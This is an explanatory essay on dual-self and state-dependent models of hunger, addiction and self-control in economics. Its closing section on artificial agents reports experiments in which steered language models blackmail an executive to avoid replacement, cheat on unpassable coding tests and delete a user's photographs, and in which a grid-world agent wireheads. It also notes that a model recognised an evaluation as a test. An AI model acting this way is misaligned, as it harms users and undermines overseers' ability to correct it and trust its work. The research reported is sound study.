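| Expected value of the evening | 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 8 | 7 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.6 |
| After years of use: chance of a hot mode | 30% | 5% |
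| Expected value of the evening | 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4 | 7 − 0.05 × 20 = 6 |

Early on she goes to the party, and after years of use she stays at home. She never wants the drug in the cold mode, yet she still takes it on one quiet evening in twenty. (The full model works out the later harm by tracking her level of addiction, which falls when she abstains.)

Laibson's cue model also predicts that people avoid cues, but it has different implications for their welfare. Stopping the former smoker in the earlier example from smoking near her friend's lit cigarette would make her 4 worse off, whereas stopping the drug user at the party would make her 20 better off.

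Taken literally, the hot mode means that no price could change what a person does. The buprenorphine patients described earlier could put a price on an extra dose while craving, so craving alone had not triggered the hot mode in them. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that cues trigger it only some of the time. But the model becomes hard to test if taking the drug is the only sign that someone has entered the hot mode.

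Economists also disagree about whether the hot mode involves preferences at all. *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling* (Embrey, 2019) reports that Bernheim and Rangel refuse to treat it as a second self, because addicts often regard what they did while craving as a mistake. Embrey objects that preferences can depend on the situation, and that Bernheim and Rangel's view contradicts revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they prefer. The objection is weak, because revealed preference assumes that choices made while craving reflect preferences, which is the point in dispute. But an addict's later regret doesn't settle the matter either, because a person who is no longer craving may have forgotten how bad the craving was and wrongly see a reasonable choice as a mistake.

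### A cost for resisting temptation

In other models both processes have preferences, and a person can resist temptation at a cost. *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification* (1999) describes a hot, emotional "go" system and a cool, reflective "know" system. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue made a similar idea mathematical, and later developed it with Bhatia in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation* (2015). In their model, deliberation serves the person's broader goals, and the affective system covers emotions and drives such as hunger. The person does what best serves her goals after subtracting the willpower it takes to depart from what the affective system favours. We can write this as

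V(x) = U(x) − h [M(x*, s) − M(x, s)].

Here x is an option, such as a snack, and U(x) is how well it serves the person's broader goals. M(x, s) is how strongly the affective system favours x in state s, and x* is the available option it favours most. The bracket therefore measures how much less the affective system favours x than x*. The willpower needed for each unit of that difference is h, and the person chooses the option with the highest V.

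Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, applies a formula of this kind to a dieter choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Judged by her goals, kale is worth 1 and the doughnut −1. In her affective system, the doughnut is worth 1 and kale 0. Suppose these affective values hold when she is mildly hungry, and strong hunger raises the doughnut's value to 3.

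| | V of kale | V of doughnut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly hungry, h = 1 | 1 − 1 × (1 − 0) = 0 | −1 | Kale |
| Very hungry, h = 1 | 1 − 1 × (3 − 0) = −2 | −1 | Doughnut |
| Very hungry, h = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × (3 − 0) = −0.5 | −1 | Kale |

Hunger reverses her choice at h = 1, although her goals and her opinion of the doughnut stay the same. If resisting were half as hard, she would still choose kale.

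The model can also produce an immediacy effect. Peysakhovich lets both systems discount the future, but the affective one discounts it more steeply. Suppose the affective system halves the value of tomorrow's snack, while the deliberative system reduces it by a tenth. A mildly hungry dieter then chooses kale for today if h is at most 2, and kale for tomorrow if h is at most 3.6. If h is 3, she eats a doughnut now and orders kale for tomorrow.

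Researchers have tried to change the two parts of the formula separately. Distraction should raise h. In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin had people choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad, and those with less spare mental capacity were more likely to choose the cake. The effect disappeared when photographs replaced the real food, which fits the model if photographs produce little affective response.

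Emotional arousal should raise M, but the evidence is weaker. In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making* (2016), arousing pictures had a negligible effect on impatience and snack choice. They modestly increased risk taking when people stood to gain, but the effects of arousal were smaller and less consistent than those of mental load on the same tasks. Pictures may be too weak a stimulus. The model also requires a state that increases desire for the particular thing on offer, and it is unclear why arousal of one kind should make a snack more tempting.

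### Getting the same choices from one function

The willpower formula looks like a description of two competing systems, but a little algebra turns it into one function. Multiplying out the bracket gives

V(x) = U(x) + h M(x, s) − h M(x*, s).

The last term is the same for every option on offer, so it can't affect which one comes out best. The person therefore chooses as though she were maximising

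u(x, s) = U(x) + h M(x, s),

which is a state-dependent utility function. With h at 1, kale is always worth 1 + 0 = 1 to the dieter. The doughnut is worth −1 + 1 = 0 when she is mildly hungry and −1 + 3 = 2 when she is very hungry. She chooses kale and then the doughnut, exactly as before. A woman with no inner conflict who simply liked doughnuts more when hungry could have the same numbers.

Embrey notes that Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Bhatia themselves derive a single-self equivalent of their model. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) also derives a two-system rule from one optimisation problem. In that model, System 1 chooses each option with a certain frequency, and System 2 may require the best option to be chosen more often. Suppose kale is the best option and System 1 would choose it 25% of the time. If System 2 requires an improvement of 30 percentage points, the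 person must choose kale at least 55% of the time. The complete rule is the most efficient way for one agent to meet this requirement.

The term that dropped out still affects how well off the dieter is. When she is mildly hungry and resists the doughnut, V is 0, but it would have been 1 if there had been no doughnut. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer showed how this loss in V can be revealed by choices between menus, the sets of options a person will face later. The table gives V for each menu the dieter might face at lunchtime, with h at 1.

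| Menu | If mildly hungry at lunch | If very hungry at lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Kale only | 1 | 1 |
| Kale and doughnut | 0 | −1 |
| Doughnut only | −1 | −1 |

If she expects to be mildly hungry, she would give up as much as 1 unit to have the doughnut taken off the menu, even though she wouldn't eat it. Under the simple function u(c,s), removing something a person won't eat is worth nothing. If she expects to be very hungry, adding kale to a menu with a doughnut is worth nothing to her, because she would eat the doughnut anyway.

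Menu choices can therefore show that temptation makes people worse off, but a defender of the one-function view can still treat the menu as part of the state, much as Laibson did with cues. Perhaps the sight of a doughnut just makes kale less enjoyable. To show that two systems exist, researchers would have to measure U and M separately, for example by asking people how well each snack serves their goals and measuring its pull without relying on the final choice. Otherwise, any split between U and M that gives the same total fits the choices equally well.

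The split matters to anyone who wants to help. Someone who assumes that the very hungry dieter's choices show her goals will conclude that she should have more doughnuts. Peysakhovich shows that software that infers people's goals this way can recommend changes that make them worse off. But he assumes that U represents a person's true interests, which the formula can't establish, and relief from hunger may be a real benefit too.

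### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have tried to separate motivation from pleasure without relying on choices alone. Kent Berridge argues that the brain has overlapping but distinct systems for "wanting" something (being motivated to get it) and "liking" it (enjoying it). Camerer and colleagues describe drugs and brain lesions that make rats work harder for food without changing how much they seem to enjoy it. Researchers judge this enjoyment from the rats' facial expressions, which Camerer and colleagues call a somewhat questionable measure but at least a clue.

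If the measure is sound, one number can't represent both how hard the rat will work for food and how much it enjoys eating it. A utility function could still describe the rat's behaviour, but we couldn't use it to judge what was good for the rat. Economists usually assume that people are better off when they get what they choose, so a similar gap between motivation and enjoyment in people would undermine much of welfare economics.

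Berridge thinks the later stages of many addictions show wanting without liking. Addicts often report that they no longer enjoy the drug but still can't resist it. Camerer and colleagues suggest that curiosity can work similarly, as when someone feels driven to find out something she is sure will make her miserable. But a person can also pursue something she doesn't enjoy because going without it is worse. For example, an addict who takes heroin to stop withdrawal gets relief, even if she feels no pleasure. The rat experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed motivation directly.

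### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013) asked whether a new bodily state could make an animal want something it had only ever found disgusting. They trained rats with two levers, following the appearance of one with a squirt of sugar water into the mouth and the other with a squirt of intensely salty water. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and shrink away from the salt lever.

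The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a state they had never experienced. When the levers next appeared, no liquid followed, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever anyway, and sniffed and nibbled it much as they did the sugar lever.

The salt lever seems to have become attractive because the rats had both learned that it predicted salt and become short of salt. If they had learned only that the lever was bad, they would have kept avoiding it until they tasted salt in their new state. Robinson and Berridge took this to mean that the brain generates wanting afresh in each state, but the homeostatic model can also explain the result if the rat remembers that the lever predicts salt and recalculates the value of salt.

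The experiment separates wanting from *remembered* liking. It doesn't show rats wanting something they wouldn't enjoy, because rats short of sodium do enjoy very salty water once they taste it. The experiments with drugs and lesions remain the better evidence that wanting can be separated from actual enjoyment.

Some of this probably applies to people. Humans share the basic design of these motivational systems with other mammals, and a person's memories of how something felt in one state may likewise be a poor guide to how much she will want it in another. Someone who has never been dependent on opioids can't know from experience how the sight of the drug would affect her in withdrawal. But lack of experience can't explain why experienced smokers underestimate their cravings. The appetite for salt is also an inborn response to a specific shortage, whereas a craving for cigarettes depends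 on a history of smoking, so it may not appear as suddenly in someone without that history. And people, unlike the rats in this experiment, can learn about a future state from what others tell them.

### Objections to two systems

Many theories distinguish the two systems by speed. A fast intuitive response comes first, and a slow deliberate one may correct it. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes newer versions in which people can have a "logical" intuition and a "heuristic" one at the same time, and deliberation may later override the heuristic one. A quick answer is therefore no longer a sure sign of impulse. This revision doesn't change the willpower formula, because U and M represent what each process favours, not the order in which they respond.

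Brain imaging may also help to tell the systems apart. Camerer and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by McClure and colleagues, who scanned people as they chose between smaller amounts of money sooner and larger amounts later. Emotion-related areas were more active when one of the options was immediate, while areas in the prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. People were more likely to choose the earlier reward when the emotion-related areas were relatively more active. But people value immediate money more, so those areas might just be responding to value. Inferring a mental process from the brain area that is active is called reverse inference. Volz and Hertwig (2016) advise researchers to treat it mainly as a source of hypotheses unless they can quantify how reliable it is.

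The psychiatrist Ainslie (2012) criticises economists' models of self-control for leaving out how motives interact while a temptation is present. Models that include willpower, he objects, tend to treat it as a separate faculty with its own strength, distinct from the motives being weighed. The formula above is open to this criticism because it includes a penalty for resisting, h, without explaining why resisting carries one. The philosopher Sripada, in *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, gives a reason to accept some division nonetheless. Willpower seems to require that a person most wants to give in and most wants to resist at the same moment. This is impossible if "most wants" refers to a single ranking, but it makes sense if deliberation and emotion each have their own.

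Embrey defends the two-system models against the criticism that they only redescribe ordinary preferences. The willpower approach can derive formulas that economists usually assume, including the one with β, and it changes what they mean. A standard economist would see only impatience in someone who overweights the present, but that person may be avoiding the discomfort of resisting temptation, and may have little willpower left after a day of tedious work. The remedy might then be to remove the temptation or lighten the work. This distinction is useful, but it needs evidence about willpower itself, because impatience and exhausted willpower can lead to the same purchase.

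Two systems may also be too few. In *We Can Do This the Easy Way or the Hard Way* (2006), Loewenstein and O'Donoghue point out that emotions often help people control themselves. Dieters learn to feel guilty about rich food, which turns a distant harm into an immediate one. If guilt cut the doughnut's pull on the very hungry dieter from 3 to 1, she would choose kale again. If it cut the pull only to 2.5, she would eat the doughnut and feel guilty. Hunger and guilt are both affective here, but they push in opposite directions. A model that adds them into one M can predict which snack she takes, but it leaves out the competition between drives that the rival view is meant to explain.

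## Which observations separate the two accounts

A dieter who eats kale when mildly hungry and a doughnut when very hungry fits both accounts. Her advance orders are more informative. If she has one state-dependent utility function and predicts accurately, her choice for a given future date and state should not depend on her state when she chooses. The value to her of eating snack c next Tuesday is u(c,s), where s is her hunger on Tuesday, and it does not depend on her hunger today, s′.

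The criterion holds only if today's hunger does not change the value of Tuesday's snack. Someone who skips two meals today may start tomorrow hungrier. A hungry person may also enjoy looking forward to Tuesday's chocolate, which benefits her now. Read and van Leeuwen's study of office workers came close to a fair test because the workers chose a week ahead for a stated time of day. Their hunger when choosing still affected what they chose.

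### Selling the same swap back and forth

Violating the criterion can be expensive. Suppose the shopper from the first section has a voucher for a bowl of fruit, which she can use only after lunch next Monday, when she will be full. The fruit will then be worth 3 units of utility to her, and a pizza would be worth 1. A euro is always worth 1 unit to her. She has the projection bias that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, with an α of 0.4.

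| Her state today | Predicted worth of fruit | Predicted worth of pizza | Most she would pay to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 3.4 | 4.6 | €1.20 to get the pizza voucher |
| Full | 3 | 1 | €2 to get the fruit voucher |

On Monday evening she is hungry, and she pays a trader €1 to exchange her fruit voucher for a pizza voucher. After lunch on Tuesday she is full, and she pays €1 to change back. If they repeat this every evening and after every lunch, then by Saturday afternoon she will have paid €10 and will hold the same fruit voucher she started with.

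A shopper who predicted accurately would value the fruit at 3 and the pizza at 1 in both states, so she would refuse the first swap. She might still want pizza for dinner on Monday. But she ranks pizza when hungry and pizza after lunch as different outcomes, so the trader can't exploit her changing appetite.

A Dutch book is a set of trades that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* treats vulnerability to Dutch books as one of the problems that changing tastes create, and considers both naive and sophisticated choosers. A naive shopper doesn't expect to change her mind, but a sophisticated one may realise on Monday evening that she would swap back on Tuesday and waste her first euro, and so keep the fruit voucher. People can therefore violate the criterion without losing money to a trader.

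### A poor self-model or a second drive

The shopper who lost €10 has only one utility function. Her mistake is that her self-model underestimates how much her tastes will change. But a shopper with two drives could make the same trades. Suppose this second shopper correctly judges the fruit to be worth 3 and the pizza 1, but hunger switches on a drive that adds 0.4 to the pull of the fruit and 3.6 to the pull of the pizza, whatever the date on the voucher. The totals are again 3.4 and 4.6. The violation therefore doesn't prove that a shopper has separate drives.

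The trader could tell the two shoppers apart by asking each, on Monday evening, what she will want after lunch next week. The shopper with the poor self-model would say pizza, while the shopper with two drives would say fruit but buy the pizza voucher anyway. The workers in Read and van Leeuwen's study gave a single answer that was both a forecast and an order, so we can't tell from their results which shopper they resembled.

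The drives account need not predict the violation. Loewenstein thought that hunger makes people short-sighted about food they can have immediately, but that a hungry person might choose between food tomorrow and food the day after just as a sated person would. If so, hunger today should not affect the choice of next week's snack. The office workers' advance choices therefore fit a poor self-model better than they fit a drive that responds only to what is available now.

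Changing one's mind on the day, as many of those office workers did, is even weaker evidence, because a person can do so without having made a mistake or having any inner conflict. Suppose a worker expects to feel slightly sick on one afternoon in ten, when fruit would be 50 units better than chocolate. On the other nine, chocolate would be 5 units better. The expected advantage of fruit is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, so she orders fruit, and nine times out of ten she switches to chocolate.

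*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Roughly, if people may learn something between the two choices, a revision rules out a consistent maximiser of expected utility only when the advance choice turns out to be strictly worse in every circumstance. The paper also shows that researchers can detect inconsistency when they can measure people's preferences in money. In the example, if the worker is consistent, she will pay up to 0.5 extra for fruit in advance, and the extra amounts she would pay on the day will also average 0.5, counting a preference for chocolate as negative. The state-at-choice criterion avoids much of this difficulty, because hungry and sated people who choose for the same afternoon face similar uncertainty about it.

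### Consistency within a state

A single utility function also limits what people can choose while their state stays the same. Economists test this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a person chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. GARP says that if a chain of such choices reveals that she likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, she must never choose B when A would have cost less.

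Suppose a bar sells sliders (small burgers) for $1 and dumplings for $2, and a customer spends $8 on two sliders and three dumplings. The bar then swaps the two prices, and she spends $8 on three sliders and two dumplings. Each time, the other bundle would have cost her only $7. No utility function in which more food is better can produce both choices.

A set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function fits it (Afriat's theorem, surveyed in Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah 2024). Echenique, Lee and Shum measure the size of violations with a "money pump index", the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting them. A trader who bought each of the two bundles for $7 and sold it to this customer for $8 would make $2 from her $16 of spending, so the index would be 12.5%.

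The test must hold the state fixed. If the customer was hungry when she made one choice and full when she made the other, a state-dependent utility function could explain both. This makes the many GARP violations that Echenique and colleagues found in supermarket records harder to interpret, because a household may shop hungry one week and full the next.

Under the drives account, choices made in one state might form a cycle if control keeps shifting between drives, with hunger determining one choice and guilt the next. But if one drive stayed in control throughout, the choices would be consistent. A cycle would therefore be evidence against a single function, while consistent choices would fit both accounts.

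Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro (2013) tested whether alcohol makes people's choices less consistent. They took a breathalyser to a New York bar and asked 317 customers to choose between combinations of sliders and dumplings or between cash lotteries, as Nathan E. Science (2014) describes on a science blog. People well above the legal driving limit satisfied GARP about as often as sober people did. They also did about as well on the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

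In a further experiment, Burghart and colleagues found that willingness to take risks varied with blood alcohol among women but not among men. Sober women were more cautious than sober men, and the difference shrank as blood alcohol rose. The one-function account predicts this kind of result, in which preferences vary with a person's state but choices within each state remain consistent. But the researchers compared different people, who had chosen how much to drink, so the women who drank most may have been bolder to begin with.

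Ham, Jahedi and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by testing alcohol's effects in a controlled laboratory experiment. They found no effect on individual decisions, including choices about food, except that people with more alcohol in their blood did *better* on a test of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement. The experiment may have missed a small effect, but its results support Burghart and colleagues' finding that drinking does not make choices chaotic.

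Consistency in one kind of choice may not carry over to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) found no correlation between how consistently people chose among risky options in an experiment and how consistently they bought food in a supermarket. So a drunk customer who is consistent in ordering dumplings may still be inconsistent about whether to have another drink.

Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, repeatedly offered six marmosets every pairing of five foods and looked for cycles, in which a monkey chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choice would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three foods. The monkeys produced one in 15.8% of sets when sated and 5.4% when hungry, although their rankings of the foods did not differ significantly between the two states.

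One function can explain this if it allows for some randomness in choice. In a common formula, the chance of taking the better of two foods is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in their value. If hunger doubles the value of every food, a difference of 1 becomes 2, and the chance of taking the better food rises from 73% to 88%. Yamada suggests a similar explanation. But a hunger drive that strongly controlled behavior would have the same effect, and the result, from only six monkeys, was barely statistically significant. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that a strong visceral state must make choices erratic.

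### Paying to lose options

If drives compete, a calm person may try to weaken one before it takes over. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, tested whether heavy drinkers would pay to do so. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited a study office every evening and took a breathalyser test. A randomly chosen third tried payments that depended on arriving sober, then chose between keeping these payments for the next six study days and receiving a fixed sum for each visit.

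| Payment per visit | If sober | If not sober |
|---|---|---|
| Sobriety incentive | Rs 120 | Rs 60 |
| Low fixed payment | Rs 90 | Rs 90 |
| Middle fixed payment | Rs 120 | Rs 120 |
| High fixed payment | Rs 150 | Rs 150 |

A man who expects to be sober most evenings would earn more from the incentive than from a fixed Rs 90, so choosing it over Rs 90 doesn't separate the two accounts. But the incentive pays at most Rs 120, and about half the men preferred it to a fixed Rs 120, while about a third preferred it to a fixed Rs 150. The men who turned down Rs 150 gave up at least Rs 30 per visit, roughly a tenth of a day's earnings, and Rs 90 whenever they arrived after drinking.

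A man with a single, accurate utility function that depends only on consumption and state would take the Rs 150, since he could still stay sober if he thought that best. He gains from the incentive only if it changes what he does later and he now disagrees with the choice he would otherwise make.

The men seem to have understood the offer. The surveyors checked their understanding, their forecasts of their own sobriety were fairly accurate on average, and demand for the incentives did not fall as the men gained experience. Some may have chosen the incentives to please the researchers, although doing so was costly. The incentives raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, mostly because men drank later in the day, but total drinking hardly changed.

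Still, paying for commitment shows only that a person expects to disagree with his later self, and separate drives are one possible reason. A man without cravings would also pay if he gave extra weight to whatever is immediate and foresaw that he would do so. So might a man with one function and a partly wrong self-model, who knows from experience that he will drink but underestimates how miserable staying sober will feel. And if the function takes cues or the options on offer as inputs, as in Laibson's model, commitment can be worthwhile even when the self-model contains no error.

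Low demand for commitment doesn't show that a drive has little effect on behavior, because people who underestimate the drive have no reason to pay for protection against it. In the food studies that Schilbach lists, about a third of American grocery shoppers accepted a commitment that might cost them something. Demand was often low in other experiments that explicitly charged for commitment. In one experiment on tedious work, 59% of people accepted a commitment when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents.

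The drivers' choices also bear on the state-at-choice criterion. Men with more alcohol in their blood when they chose were less likely to want incentives for the following week. Schilbach's estimates imply that a man at 0.09%, the control group's average, was about 10 percentage points less likely than a sober man to prefer the incentives to a fixed Rs 120. Being drunk may have made sobriety the following week look less attractive. But Schilbach notes that the men who arrived sober may have been those for whom the incentives worked.

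### Goods that cannot relieve the state

In 1996 Loewenstein expected hunger not to change people's patience about money or sex, but Skrynka and Vincent found that it affected patience about money and song downloads as well as food.

Simple versions of both accounts fail to explain this spillover. If hunger changes only the value of food, or creates a separate drive only for food, it should not make people more impatient for songs. Skrynka and Vincent point out that a general hot system, such as the one Metcalfe and Mischel proposed, would make people impatient about everything. But then hunger should have affected songs as much as chocolate. Loewenstein's general function can fit a partial spillover, but it would fit a full spillover or none equally well.

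Skrynka and Vincent suggest three explanations. The brain may be unable to adjust its valuations separately for each good, which would count against drives with separate controls. Hunger may also favour taking a reliable reward over looking for something better, as it does in honeybees, which keep to known food sources when hungry. Or a song may make hunger easier to bear, in which case music relieves the state a little and a single function would predict that hungry people want it sooner.

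To test the idea that songs are a comfort, an experiment could offer downloads that nobody can play until after breakfast. If hungry people were still less willing to wait, comfort could not be the reason. Another test could offer a choice between some songs in a week and more songs in a month. Loewenstein thought that hunger makes people less patient only when one of the options is immediate, so hunger should not affect this choice.

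Alcohol seems to have a similar spillover. *Economic Behavior under the Influence of Alcohol* found in a laboratory experiment that drinking made people more impatient about money but changed their attitude to risk very little. In Chennai, the sobriety incentives raised the drivers' savings by more than 50% compared with men who received similar payments whether or not they had been drinking. The men's spending on alcohol fell by only about Rs 9 a day, which doesn't easily explain the extra savings. A savings account that locked money away until the end of the study also raised savings, but it didn't raise them further for men who already had the sobriety incentives. Schilbach concludes that drunkenness itself had weakened the men's self-control over money.

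The direction of a spillover can differ between states. Loewenstein expected hunger, pain, anger and craving to make people selfish. In the experiment by Ham and colleagues, alcohol made people more generous when dividing money with someone else. If every strong state activated the same hot system, these states should affect generosity in more similar ways, although drunkenness may be too unlike hunger or pain for a fair comparison.

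### Same behaviour, different mechanism

The table compares these observations with the two accounts and splits the one-function account by how well people predict themselves. Utility is assumed to depend only on consumption and state.

| Observation | One function, accurate self-model | One function, poor self-model | Separate drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger today changes the order for next week | No | Yes | Only if the drive also affects plans |
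| Choices within one state go round in a circle | Only by random error | Only by random error | Possible if control keeps passing between drives |
| A person pays to lose options | No | Possible | Yes, if she foresees the drive |
| Hunger changes patience about songs | Only if hunger can affect any good | Only if hunger can affect any good | Only if hunger also switches on something more general |
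| A person forecasts that she will want fruit but orders pizza | No | No | Yes |

Someone could object that the accounts differ here only because the table takes each in a narrow form, and that, taken more broadly, they allow the same behaviour and differ only in mechanism. For any theory of drives that specifies what a person will choose, given her state now, her state later and the options on offer, we can define a function that assigns 1 to the option she will choose in those circumstances and 0 to every other option. A person who maximises this function makes the same choices. We can also turn any state-dependent function into a set of drives by supposing that each state switches on its own drive.

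The mechanism would still matter to anyone who wants to help people choose. Suppose a shopper plans on a full stomach to have fruit for dinner, but takes pizza when she is hungry. Krügel and Uhl (2021) discuss a similar problem in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*. If people give in to a bias for the present, they make the error when they consume, and economists tend to side with the earlier plan. If people fail to foresee how their tastes will change, they make the error when they plan, and economists would side with the later choice. Krügel and Uhl warn that an outside observer can hardly tell which has happened. The shopper's switch from fruit to pizza could therefore justify advising her either to keep to her plan or to drop it.

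The best reply to the equivalence argument is that it covers only circumstances in which we already know what the person will choose. The function made of ones and zeros lists those choices and can't be used to predict what she will do in new circumstances. The two shoppers with vouchers make identical trades, but they might respond differently if each were shown, while hungry, a record of how much she enjoyed fruit and pizza after past lunches. The shopper with the poor self-model would have a reason to correct her forecast and keep the fruit. The shopper with two drives already knew that she would prefer fruit, so she would have nothing to correct and might go on paying. A defender of the equivalence can add "has seen the record" to the list of states, but can fill in the ones and zeros only after watching what each shopper does.

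## Internal-state variables in artificial agents

The two shoppers with vouchers were hard to tell apart because an observer sees only their trades. Researchers can look inside an artificial agent, copy it, and change one internal variable while holding everything else fixed. Without needing to know whether the agent feels anything, they can then test whether the variable alters its choices and whether it predicts that effect.

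Loewenstein defined a visceral factor partly by how it feels, so the definition needs adapting for artificial agents. An internal variable is a reasonable analogue of hunger or fear if it lasts for several steps, depends on the agent's history or situation, shifts many trade-offs in a common direction, and changes the agent's choices when someone alters it directly. A momentary reaction to one word is too brief to count, and the memory that a certain door is locked affects only plans that involve that door. A battery gauge that no other part of a robot uses fails the last condition, however accurate it is, because altering its reading wouldn't change the robot's choices.

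### Needs that programmers build in

The clearest candidates for visceral states in artificial agents are needs that programmers deliberately give them. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes variables such as available energy, heat and strain on moving parts. Each has a preferred range, and its next value depends on its present value, the agent's action and the surroundings. The agent receives its usual reward for a task, minus a penalty for leaving these ranges. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents also observe their own internal condition, so a researcher could alter that reading and see how the agents' behaviour changes.

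*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) uses needs of this kind in small grid worlds. In one, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The reward for succeeding shrinks with time, from 0.91 at step 64 to 0.55 at step 320. The agent also has needs to explore, to grasp and to open, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They start at 0.5 and grow with every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while grasping or opening something normally removes the corresponding need. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the reward is the fall in total need, which here is the sum of the squared needs.

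If the need to grasp is 0.4, picking up the key earns 0.4² = 0.16, ignoring the small growth at each step. A new view earns 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09 if the need to explore is 0.5, but 1² − 0.9² = 0.19 if that need is 1. A stronger need to explore can therefore make a new view earn more than picking up the key. But it doesn't affect the choice between grasping and opening, because the formula adds up the needs separately. Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which thirst also lowers the value of food, is a closer analogue of hunger.

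In the same study, the agent can reset all three needs to zero with a press. At the starting levels this earns a reward of 0.75, three times as much as picking up the key, and an agent that keeps pressing keeps its needs satisfied without solving anything. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains. The agent relieves the need without changing what caused it, much as a person does by taking a painkiller.

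Programmers can also decide whether an agent has one utility function or several drives. Yoshida and colleagues mention agents made of sub-agents that each learn to satisfy one need and compete to choose the next action. Such an agent might, by the equivalence argument, behave exactly like one that adds its needs together, but anyone who reads the program can tell them apart.

### Agents with memory

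Many agents carry information forward in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the agent's network updates at every step. The hidden state is designed to persist and to depend on the agent's history, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers will represent. They may work more as a record of facts than as a mood. An agent that has fallen into two pits might have stored where the pits are, or it might have become more cautious about everything. A researcher could test this by transferring its hidden state to a copy of the agent that is about to enter an unfamiliar maze. If the copy then avoided risks unrelated to pits, the hidden state would contain something like fear.

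Most language models have no hidden state of this kind. They are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can use what they computed for earlier tokens. Any lasting state in a conversation therefore depends heavily on the transcript.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

While a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a vector, or pattern in these activations, that goes with a concept such as fear. They can also add the vector to the activations as the model runs, which is called steering.

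In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic identified vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then compared its average activations for that emotion with those for the others. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000 mg.

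The researchers had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means the model would choose the activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. The steering applied only to the words describing that activity, so it was more like making one dish smell better than making the diner hungry.

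Steering throughout a task is a better test of a general state. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers used an earlier version of the model for this scenario because the final version too often recognised it as a test. In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strengthened it.

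Desperation thus pushed two different decisions in the same direction. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether the mood is good or bad. It also did not depend on emotional language, since in one coding task steering with "desperate" made the model cheat every time with no clear sign of desperation in its text.

The evidence that these states last is weaker. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters to the text at that point. They also trained a classifier to detect a character's lasting emotion even when the text did not express it. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. Earlier text still has an effect. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" vector was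 less active just before the model replied if the user had first said that their marriage had been going badly than if they had said it had been going well. The lasting part of the state seems to be the text of the conversation, which the model uses as it writes.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) identified similar vectors in nine small models from five families, and steering with them changed behaviour in models of every size tested. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, identified a "pain" direction that they distinguish from fear, sadness and negative emotion in general. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials when Ferrara added the pain direction, and in 16% to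 29% when he added one for sadness.

"Pain" may be a misleading name, though. When Ferrara steered models this way and had them complete "I feel", they often wrote words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but never words for physical pain.

### States that conversations produce

Steering can create states that never occur in ordinary use, so researchers also need to measure how conversation alone affects a model's state. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that the average score for frustration expressed by Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or more, compared with fewer than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

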